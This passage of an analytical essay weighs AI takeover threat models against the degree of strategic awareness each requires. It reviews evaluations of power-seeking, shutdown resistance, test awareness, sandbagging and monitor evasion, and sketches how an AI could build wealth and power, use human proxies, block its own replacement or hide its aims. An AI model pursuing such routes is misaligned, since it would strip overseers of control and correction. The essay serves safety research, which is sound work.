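A system could avoid banks by holding cryptocurrency, or by finding a person to act as the legal owner in return for a share. If it used cryptocurrency, it would still have to deal with landlords and suppliers who expect a legal owner. A human partner could handle them and supply the institutional knowledge the system lacks, but could also steal the money. To prevent that, the system would have to know how to enforce the deal or make the partner want to keep it.

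### How long compounding takes

If a business starts with wealth *W*₀ and grows by a fraction *g* each year, it takes

*t* = ln(*W*/*W*₀) / ln(1 + *g*)

years to reach *W*. Suppose an AI starts with $100,000, as Luna did, reinvests every dollar, pays no tax and never has a bad year.

| Growth per year | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.3 | 50.5 |
| 50% | 11.4 | 22.7 |
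| 100% | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 33-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The last row uses Gemini 4 Carbon's result in Vending-Bench 2, where $500 became $16,484. That rate could hardly continue, because a single machine has a limited number of customers. To invest $100,000 at the same return, the AI would need 200 machines in the first year, about 6,600 in the second and more than 200,000 in the third, along with people to fill them. Growth of 50% a year would be excellent for a real company, and at that rate the AI would need more than two decades to turn $100,000 into $1 billion.

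Over such a long period, the owner would probably replace the model many times. When Gemini lost money at the café, GPT took over the same business. An AI that wanted to use the wealth itself would have to prevent its replacement or make sure its successors shared its aims, and either would take more awareness than running the business.

Other people would notice the business growing long before it made the AI powerful, but few of them would want to stop it. The owner would see the growth in the first month's accounts, and the tax authority would see it after the first profitable year. By the time the business was worth $10 million, it would probably have employees, competitors and lenders who studied its figures. Most people who notice a fast-growing company would rather invest in it or sell it something than stop it. They would have a reason to intervene only if they learned that the AI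 meant to use the profits for something its owner had not agreed to, and the AI might not have to reveal that for years.

An AI could gain control of money faster by managing it for others than by starting with a small sum and growing it. If a pension fund hired an AI to manage $1 billion, the AI would control that sum on its first day. It would need to be good at investing and trusted by the fund, and AI systems may gain that trust through ordinary good work. Illegal trading or theft could also be faster, but would give banks and police a reason to intervene early.

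### From wealth to power

An AI with money gains some power even if it never planned to. An AI that pays wages can tell people what to do at work. If the purchasing agent becomes a pallet maker's only large customer, the agent can demand lower prices, and it could discover this by asking for a discount and getting one.

Lasting power is harder to buy, because a government can still take everything from a rich person or company. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003, and the state then broke up his oil company. He knew far more about Russian politics than the purchasing agent does, but he still failed to protect his wealth.

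An AI that lacked strategic knowledge could try to buy it. Companies hire lawyers and lobbyists for this purpose, and an agent that wanted a building permit could leave nearly all the strategy to them. It would only need to notice that it had a problem and find the right kind of adviser. Money is therefore a better substitute for awareness here than trial and error, because an AI can pay for advice before it makes a mistake.

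Advisers are less useful when the client is trying to keep power that others want to take away. A lawyer would ask who the client was and might refuse to help after finding out. Without some understanding of politics, the AI could not judge whether a lobbyist was giving it good advice or just taking its money. It would also have to decide which governments to fear and when to spend its wealth openly. A leading system that spent its money on computing power to pull ahead of its rivals would face the same decisions as one attempting a sudden takeover.

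How much the AI needs to know at this step depends on how much it owns and how it uses what it owns. An AI running a $10 million business has to deal mainly with the business's owner, its bank and perhaps a local council, so institutional awareness may be enough. If an AI controlled most of a country's freight and used it against the government's wishes, it would have to predict how ministers, the army and foreign states might respond, and its human advisers could side with any of them.

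## How much strategic awareness current AI systems have

Language models are trained on company law, political memoirs and histories of coups, which contain a great deal of information about how ministers and soldiers behave. But a model may know this information without using it to plan, and may use it to plan without tending to seek power. Researchers have tested models' knowledge, their use of it in planning and their tendency to seek power, mostly separately, and a low score on one is weak evidence about the others.

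### Power-seeking on a Linux machine

To measure how often models seek power on a small scale, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, made seven frontier models act as the administrator of an isolated Linux computer. One task asks for a new user account, "auditor", that can only read the system's logs. A model that creates the account and also gives itself full control of the machine is seeking power, because the task didn't call for it. The benchmark covers five kinds of behaviour:

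- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- increased autonomy, such as taking privileges the task doesn't need
- resource acquisition, such as hoarding computing power
- environment modification, such as disabling security monitoring
- strategic concealment, such as deleting the record of its commands

Each run consisted of ten tasks in one long conversation. Some runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, some had both, and some had neither. Each model did ten runs of each version, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models.

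A language model judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human checkers confirmed 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no other model above 1.54%. Gemini's rate may be too high because it could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them unasked, apparently out of confusion rather than ambition.

Low rates are informative only if the judge can recognise power-seeking, so the researchers also ran a positive control, a test in which the behaviour should certainly appear. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to carry on despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge therefore catches blatant cases, though perhaps not subtle ones. The result also suggests that Gemini's low rate in ordinary runs was not due to an inability to seek power.

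SysAdmin measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, so a low rate does not show a lack of awareness. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected rate of 1.03%, but it often compared its pass rate with the 70% threshold after finishing a task. In one run it wrote that it was at 69% and went back to repair earlier failures. It had connected its test results to its own survival and planned accordingly, which is local strategic awareness. It said openly what it was doing and never took extra privileges or hid anything.

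Grok 4 Fast's score of zero is less reassuring, because it usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns, before reaching the point where other models began to misbehave. Across all seven models, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. A more persistent model might therefore seek power more often without understanding anything new.

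The rates also depend on what counts as power-seeking. During some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70%. They recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Opus argued that an attacker could have copied the code from its instructions. It was wrong, but an administrator that obeyed anyone who quoted a code would be easy to hijack, so the refusals may reflect caution more than self-preservation.

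Other settings have produced much more misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, about 21%, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Going beyond the scope of a hacking exercise is not necessarily power-seeking, and the two rates measure different things. Still, the incident is a reason not to assume that a rate from routine Linux work applies elsewhere.

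Training can also lower a measured rate without changing much else. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the benchmark.

### What models know about their own situation

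*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Risto Uuk and colleagues, reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including several tests of situational awareness. Three reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered the whole property, and produced results that would carry over to real use.

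Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", including self-preservation and strategic deception. Two studies gave conflicting evidence on autonomous replication, the ability of a model to make and maintain copies of itself. The evidence leaned against only one property, situational awareness, which was rated "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely each property is.

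Strategic awareness is hard to assess partly because a model can appear to know about itself when it is only recalling its training data. It may recognise a test because it has seen the test in that data, and it may describe its own behaviour by repeating what people usually write about language models. Phuong and colleagues designed a study to control for this, and the models failed its situational awareness tasks. The reviewers thought it the strongest of the 19 studies. But stricter scoring would change the overall rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

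The reviewers stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and newer models seem more aware of their situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, considered whether a task was testing its alignment and whether to do badly on purpose so its developers would deploy it. By July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out international priorities for AI safety research, called such behaviour a major practical challenge to safety testing.

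A model might still recognise a test from memory or from surface clues. That matters when judging whether the model has insight into itself, but less when judging its strategic awareness, which only requires that the model plan with what it knows, however it learned it. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 placed smaller orders when it remembered the paper about its simulated vending machine.

Models can also get their situation badly wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A system that accepts such instructions can do real damage while treating everything as an exercise, and better situational awareness might have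 prevented some of the damage in these cases.

### Planning against other powerful actors

War games come closer to measuring global strategic awareness than tests of situational awareness do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

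The models chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. They usually predicted roughly what would happen next. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. For comparison, 325 points separate the lowest level of nuclear threat from the first use of tactical nuclear weapons.

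The models also used a picture of their opponent when planning, as strategic awareness requires. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had said it would. Payne interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it later, which requires some idea of what the other side believes.

That picture was least reliable at the most important moments. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of them. When a scenario set a final turn, it escalated sharply before time ran out and won six games out of eight. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real strike, but it didn't account for this in its forecast and predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2's next move ended the game in nuclear war.

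A system planning a takeover could misjudge governments in the same way. But people make similar mistakes, and these three models are no longer the best available.

The games also leave out most of what makes power hard to gain. Each had two players, with no allies, parliaments or companies. Payne gave every model an army and a list of options, whereas an AI seeking power would have to obtain an army and think of the options itself. All the opponents were language models, so the results don't show how well a model would predict human leaders. Since the models were playing heads of state in a contest, their willingness to escalate is weak evidence of whether they would seek power for themselves.

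In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers negotiate in private, make alliances and often break them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose chat models with no special training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games against fixed opponents, with three rounds of negotiation before each move. Larger models generally scored higher, and the smallest did worst. The models had error rates of 6 to 14%.

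A high score in Diplomacy doesn't necessarily come from skill with alliances. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players couldn't talk to each other, but by only 0.65 points when they could, a lead that could easily be chance. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much of the research on language models in this game focuses more on who wins than on the negotiations. The rules of Diplomacy are also fixed and public, so players can't invent a weapon, bribe an official or start a company.

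Forecasting tests avoid the artificial rules by using real events, but a model's forecast is worthless if it has already read how the crisis ended. Telling it to ignore the outcome doesn't reliably help. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) therefore examines how models reason about a crisis while it is still unfolding, using only the information available at each moment. It cites earlier research in which models changed their forecasts too little and too inconsistently when new evidence arrived. Payne's models made a similar mistake when they kept expecting restraint. The paper also cites a 2024 result in which models did much worse than expert forecasters, but that result is too old to show how today's models would compare.

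Even a model that matched expert forecasters would still make mistakes. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers usually define the top standard by pooling the predictions of several experts, and those experts are often wrong. Forecasters also have an easier task than a system seeking power, because predicting an election doesn't change its result. Such a system would have to predict how people would respond to each of its possible moves, and no test described here measures that with real people.

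### What is in short supply

These results fit the idea that language models acquired broad knowledge about power early. GPT-3 already had much of it in 2020, and newer models can use such knowledge in a plan, at least in a game. If so, something other than a lack of this knowledge may be keeping current systems from being more dangerous. The most likely candidates are unreliability, weak long-term planning, and a lack of opportunity.

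Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control: acting autonomously on long plans, deception, predicting people's beliefs and motives, situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and making copies that can survive in new places. They don't list knowledge about power separately, although several of the seven would be hard to use well without it. They say that for loss of control to occur, an AI system must also tend to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do so.

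In February 2026, they judged that AI could not yet operate autonomously for long enough for loss of control to occur. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but on longer ones they lost track of their progress and failed to adapt to obstacles. This is already out of date. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks, such as recreating a complex program in another language without seeing its source code.

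Such a task has a clear goal, since the copy should do what the original does. Seizing power has no comparable specification, and models are weaker at open-ended work. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also misread some subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research problem it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tests were too easy to show its limits.

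A small error rate can ruin a long plan even if the planner understands the world perfectly. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and repairs half of them would succeed about 61% of the time. The losses in MMM-Bench may partly reflect the same gap between understanding and execution, on a much smaller scale.

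METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main conclusion, according to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), is that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, in which AI runs without authorisation, but not to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

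The judgement was similar for Anthropic's models a few months later. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

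"Limited capabilities" doesn't necessarily mean that the models lacked strategic awareness. It could mean that a model knows too little about the world, or that it makes too many errors, plans badly over long periods or can't act without getting caught. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve.

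Capability alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and ability to evade monitoring (*E*), which includes situational awareness. They multiplied the scores:

loss-of-control score = *M* · *C* · *E*

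Because the factors are multiplied, a low score on one keeps the result low. If a model had *M* = 0.2, *C* = 0.9 and *E* = 0.8, the result would be 0.144. Raising *C* to its maximum of 1 would increase the result only to 0.16, while doubling *M* would increase it to 0.288.

Huang and colleagues then ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim and try to get past a monitor. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, and the two differed most in evading the monitor. The researchers built each simulation from the same kinds of behaviour they had scored, so the correlation doesn't show that the score would predict a real loss of control. The results still suggest that models with similar capabilities can differ a good deal in risk.

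Opportunity is probably the easiest of the missing conditions to supply. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The purchasing agent would gain much more opportunity if the firm connected it to the payroll system, even if it learned nothing new about power. An AI can also gain opportunity by accident. In the four security incidents that Anthropic investigated, a setup mistake gave Claude access to the real internet.

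## Whether needing less awareness makes a threat more likely

The purchasing agent can start splitting orders long before any AI system understands how governments would respond to a takeover. This suggests that threats requiring less awareness are more likely in the near term, because AI systems will meet the weaker requirement sooner and more of them will meet it.

A threat model that requires less awareness isn't necessarily more likely, because it has to rely on other conditions, such as careless owners or fierce competition, which may also be improbable. Adding a requirement to a scenario can't make it more probable. For example, there can't be more burglars who have a key and know the alarm code than burglars who have a key. But this rule applies when two cases differ only in the extra requirement, and threat models differ in much more than that. Removing global awareness from a planned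 takeover doesn't make the takeover easier, because the system can no longer tell when to act.

### The condition for a fair comparison

To compare two threats, we have to fix the same outcome and the same period for both, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity within ten years. The probability of each threat is then

P(threat) = P(awareness) × P(rest | awareness).

P(awareness) is the probability that AI systems in use have the grade of awareness the threat requires. P(rest | awareness) is the probability that everything else in the threat model happens if they do. Let *L* stand for the remaining conditions of a threat that requires only local awareness, and *G* for those of a planned takeover, which requires global awareness. The low-awareness threat is more likely when

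P(local) × P(*L* | local) > P(global) × P(*G* | global).

Suppose, for illustration, that P(local) is 1, because current systems already have local awareness, and that P(global) is 0.4. The low-awareness threat is then more likely than the takeover only if its remaining conditions are more than 0.4 times as probable as the takeover's. If P(global) is 0.9, they have to be more than 0.9 times as probable.

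For example, suppose the takeover's remaining conditions have a 10% chance of being met and those of the low-awareness threat have a 6% chance:

| P(global) | Planned takeover | Low-awareness threat | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 6% | Low-awareness threat |
| 0.9 | 9% | 6% | Planned takeover |

The low-awareness threat is the same in both rows. It is no longer the more likely threat in the second row only because global awareness has become more common. The simple argument is therefore strongest while most AI systems have a narrow view of the world, and it weakens as they improve.

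The period when AI systems have only local awareness may be short. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that training on large amounts of internet text is poorly suited to keeping a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Current models already know a great deal about power, though it is less clear how well they can plan with that knowledge. If their planning catches up with their knowledge quickly, needing only local awareness makes a threat little more likely.

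### Which of Carlsmith's premises change

Carlsmith's argument for existential risk has six premises about the period up to 2070, each with a rough probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The last column of this table adds a judgement about what would happen to each probability if the argument required only local awareness.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate (2021) | With only local awareness |
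|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build capable, strategically aware planners | 65% | Higher |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Higher |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Probably lower |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Lower |
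| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | Lower |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Unchanged |

Multiplying the six premises' probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith was very uncertain about this figure. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The second premise becomes more likely to be true because most of Carlsmith's doubt about it came from the possibility that planning with strategic awareness isn't very useful. Collections of specialised systems might do most tasks instead. If so, that would undermine an argument about systems that understand how power works, but not one about systems that understand only their own jobs.

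The third premise probably becomes weaker. A misaligned system can look attractive by behaving well until it is deployed, but to do this deliberately it has to understand what it would gain from deployment. Without that understanding, it has less reason to pretend, so ordinary tests should catch more of its faults. Carlsmith also thinks narrower abilities make alignment easier and the stakes lower. A system that is very good at one kind of science but bad at hacking and persuasion seems much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer. Still, developers can reward the wrong thing at any grade of awareness, as the firm did when it rewarded the purchasing agent for low costs.

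The gains are smaller than they look. The first two premises multiply to 0.52, so even if both became certain, the total would not quite double. If the third, fourth and fifth each became a fifth less likely, the total would be back at about 5%. Given what people have learned about AI since 2021, the first premise also now looks much more likely than 65% even if it requires full strategic awareness, so relaxing that requirement would raise its probability less.

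Carlsmith seems to have considered less aware systems a smaller danger. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points to his estimate for power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit all six premises, including those in which systems lack one of his three properties. He also wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if strategically aware planners turned out not to be uniquely useful. But he didn't estimate the likelihood of scenarios without power-seeking.

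### Whether people would notice and correct the problem

Carlsmith worries less about systems that don't seek power, because they won't fight the people trying to stop them. He compares them to a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to avoid cleanup. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct such a problem before it became existential.

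The argument applies only partly to a system with narrow awareness, because such a system may seek power and resist correction within the setting it understands. The purchasing agent might mislead the auditor, whose methods it knows, but it can't prepare for the bank's fraud department if it doesn't know the bank has one. So people the system doesn't know about should have an easier time correcting it than people it does know about, provided they have some reason to look.

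Weaker systems are also more likely to be caught misbehaving, because they are worse at predicting when they will be caught. Carlsmith calls the resulting incidents warning shots. They could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some kinds of automation. He notes that humanity has held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, probably too far, and ethical objections have mostly prevented human cloning.

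However, people may get few such warnings. The understanding a system needs to see the benefits of power may be closely related to the understanding it needs to avoid getting caught. If a system acquires the second soon after the first, systems may seek power clumsily for only a short time. Training could also leave a system misbehaving only where nobody will notice, as in Christiano's example of server tampering.

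A harmful thing also doesn't need awareness to be hard to remove. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses as closer comparisons to misaligned AI than contamination is, because they are good at copying themselves, though they lack the intelligence he is worried about. Influence-seeking patterns that happen to pass every check could persist similarly.

A more serious objection is that people may notice a problem and still not correct it. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. Emitters profit from emissions that harm everyone. An AI developer might accept a risk to the whole world for similar reasons, particularly if a rival would take the same risk anyway.

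Usefulness makes it harder to resist giving a misaligned AI influence. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees would take power if they could. But if a pandemic began and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine, somebody would want to use their abilities, and senate candidates would soon want their advice too. The chimpanzees could gain a great deal of influence without planning an escape.

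Dependence also makes correction harder. Withdrawing the purchasing agent in its first week would be a nuisance, but withdrawing it after the human buyers have left might stop the firm's lorries. People who profit from a system may also lobby against reforming it, even if the system doesn't understand lobbying. The containment argument is strongest when only the AI resists correction, but in the slower threat models much of the resistance often comes from people.

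Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful comparison, since countries have avoided using them in war for more than eighty years. But people had seen what the bombs did to two cities, and leaders could expect retaliation within hours. The gradual threats have no such clear example, and the people who benefit from automation now may not be the ones who suffer from it later. The nuclear comparison would become more useful if an AI system caused an obvious disaster.

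### What each threat model relies on instead

Each threat model has to replace the awareness it leaves out. The table lists the main substitutes and what could take them away.

| Threat model | What it relies on instead of broader awareness | What could take this away |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by a single plan | A technical lead so large that mistakes hardly matter, or very careless defenders | Rivals with similar AI, or a firm response to failed attempts |
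| Influence-seeking inside institutions | Checks that miss the same systems, managers who reward good results with authority, and a shock that removes supervision in many places at once | Varied checks and manual backups |
| Accumulation through commerce | Owners who leave the profits with the AI, paid advisers, and years of growth | Owners who withdraw the money or replace the model |
| Loss of control without power-seeking | Competition, lost human skills, and people who profit from delay | Agreements between competitors, and people who keep the skills |

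Most of these substitutes involve human decisions over a long period. A very fast takeover requires only a few bad human decisions, because people have no time to make more. If the danger grows over ten years, the threat model has to include a reason why companies and governments keep using the systems after the first failures. Competition might be that reason, but only if it stays strong throughout.

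A threat that relies on many human mistakes can still be likely if the mistakes share a cause. Suppose a slow threat requires ten governments to ignore a warning, and each has a 70% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten ignore it is about 3%. If they all follow the same market leader, the chance could be close to 70%. Competition makes the slow threat models more plausible mainly by pushing many people towards the same mistake.

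Some substitutes for strategic awareness also work too slowly for threat models that involve rapid harm. Selection needs repeated rounds of testing and replacement, which may take years, and human skills take time to disappear.

### When a person supplies the strategy

The missing awareness could also come from a person who wants power. For example, an intelligence agency could use an AI that is extraordinarily good at hacking and persuasion but has no plans of its own. The agency could choose the AI's targets, tell it when to hide and decide how to respond when another country notices. Stuxnet, the sophisticated computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked like this on a small scale, with people doing the years of planning.

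People using AI to seize power could become a danger earlier than an AI that plans for itself, because the AI has to do less. The result could also be an existential catastrophe if a small group permanently took control from everyone else. But this is misuse more than misalignment, because the AI does what its operators want and the harm comes from their aims. A perfectly obedient system would be just as useful to them, so better alignment might not help at all.

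The plan requires as much awareness as before, but the change affects how people might prevent it. The agency has to communicate with its AI and move money and equipment, and investigators can look for signs of both. One person can also closely direct only so many systems, although better AI planning would raise that number.

An AI that hires lobbyists to protect its wealth is a mixed case. It counts as misalignment because the unwanted goal is the AI's own, even though people supply the strategy.

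### Why a narrow system would want so much power

Every threat model with power-seeking also needs a reason to expect AI to seek enough power to be catastrophic. Several researchers have tried to supply one with mathematical theorems. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
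- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, even among those who would like to be richer. An argument for existential risk has to show that AI systems would seek power on that scale, and he thinks the leading theorems support only weaker claims.

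For instance, a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximize total value by its own standards. In the model, the agent is willing to drain any region it doesn't care about, and prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. The model doesn't establish whether a real AI would care so little about a region with people in it. Other theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid being shut down, but neither tendency amounts to seeking control over humanity. Thorstad also cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that a theorem that assumes little about an AI's designers can establish only a few such tendencies.

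Threat models that require only narrow awareness avoid Thorstad's objection to treating an AI as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. A narrow system could be foolish in both respects. The purchasing agent, for example, might help push people out of the economy without representing the economy at all, so even a good understanding of ethics might not stop it.

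But narrow awareness makes the main gap wider. The agent has a reason to want a higher spending limit, because it can see what the limit does, but no reason to want control of a country that doesn't appear in its plans. It might come to understand more and want more, but then the threat requires broad awareness. Or thousands of agents might each take a little power until people have almost none left, but then we would need to explain why nobody takes it back.

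Thorstad also asks whether a threat would survive a simple technical fix, and threats from narrow systems tend not to. If the agent splits its orders to stay under the signature limit, the firm can apply the limit to each supplier's weekly total. A system that understands the firm might find another way to avoid the limit, whereas one that had learned only to split orders would have to learn a new method.

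Thorstad's challenge shows that the theorems are inadequate, but it doesn't show that AI systems won't seek catastrophic amounts of power. Among the threat models that need little awareness, only passive loss of control is completely unaffected by the challenge, because it doesn't require any AI to pursue power.

### Paths that need broad awareness only at the end

A threat may require more awareness at some stages than at others, which the comparison so far has left out. AI systems might gain money and authority with only local awareness, and need global awareness years later, when somebody tries to take them back. The threat could then start soon, before any system understands enough to finish it.

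For such a path, the relevant P(global) is the one at the later date. Taking over may also be easier from a strong position. An AI that starts in a laboratory has to obtain factories, money and access, while one that runs a large part of the economy already has them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that narrow systems gain a position people can't easily reverse, a 90% chance that later systems have global awareness, and a 25% chance that those systems then seek and win control. The product is 6.75%, compared with 4% for the early takeover in the first table. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a path that requires global awareness can be more likely when that awareness is required only later.

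The systems that finish the takeover can be different from the ones that began it. If the firm replaces its purchasing agent, the new model may have none of the old one's goals. But it inherits the accounts and the suppliers, and the firm's staff no longer know how to buy tyres themselves. If the new model is misaligned for unrelated reasons, it starts from a much better position than its predecessor did. So the early stage doesn't have to involve a long-term plan, or even power-seeking.

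As in Christiano's story, a system might also behave well until society is too weak to stop it. Carlsmith notes that other misaligned systems could cause that weakness. These systems could be much less strategically aware than the one that benefits.

Mixed paths give people more time to make the early gains reversible. But the early stage looks like a successful business, so there may be no incident to prompt them to do so.

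### Earlier harm is not the same as existential harm

A threat that starts sooner is not necessarily more likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose a threat that requires little strategic awareness begins now and has a 0.5% chance of becoming catastrophic each year, while a planned takeover becomes possible in five years and then has a 2% chance each year. Over the next ten years, the total risk is about 5% from the first threat and about 10% from the takeover, because the takeover's higher annual risk outweighs its later start.

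Existential harm is also far worse than $1 trillion in damage, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, yet governments there and elsewhere kept control. This is why he gave only a 40% chance that misaligned power-seeking on the trillion-dollar scale would go on to disempower humanity, even assuming all his earlier premises.

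Narrow systems could plausibly cause fraud, blackouts or a financial crash before any AI was capable of taking over the world. These harms would be good reasons to restrict such systems, whatever their relevance to human extinction. But they would mostly be evidence about the first steps of a threat model, and much weaker evidence about whether society would recover.

### What experts have estimated

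In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to compare the likelihood of several of these threats, and 75 replied. The survey, which Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses, asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. Three of these were a single superintelligence, Christiano's influence-seeking systems and his systems that pursue easily measured goals. The others were war, deliberate misuse and anything else.

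On average, the researchers gave each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%. The scenarios require very different amounts of awareness, so the researchers don't seem to have thought that needing less of it made a threat much more likely. But they disagreed widely. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the typical respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

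The scenarios also differed in how bad the outcome had to be. The superintelligence scenario required a future with very little of what people value, while the scenario about easily measured goals required only that people permanently lose *some* influence over the future. Other things being equal, the scenario with the less severe outcome should be rated more probable, but it hardly was. The answers are more than six years old, so they are mainly useful as history.

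More recent surveys distinguish less between the scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to read them. The paper also reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

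Christiano's view has changed since he described the two slower scenarios. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, but by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). That November, he began a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would make the important decisions, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition does not include passive loss of control.

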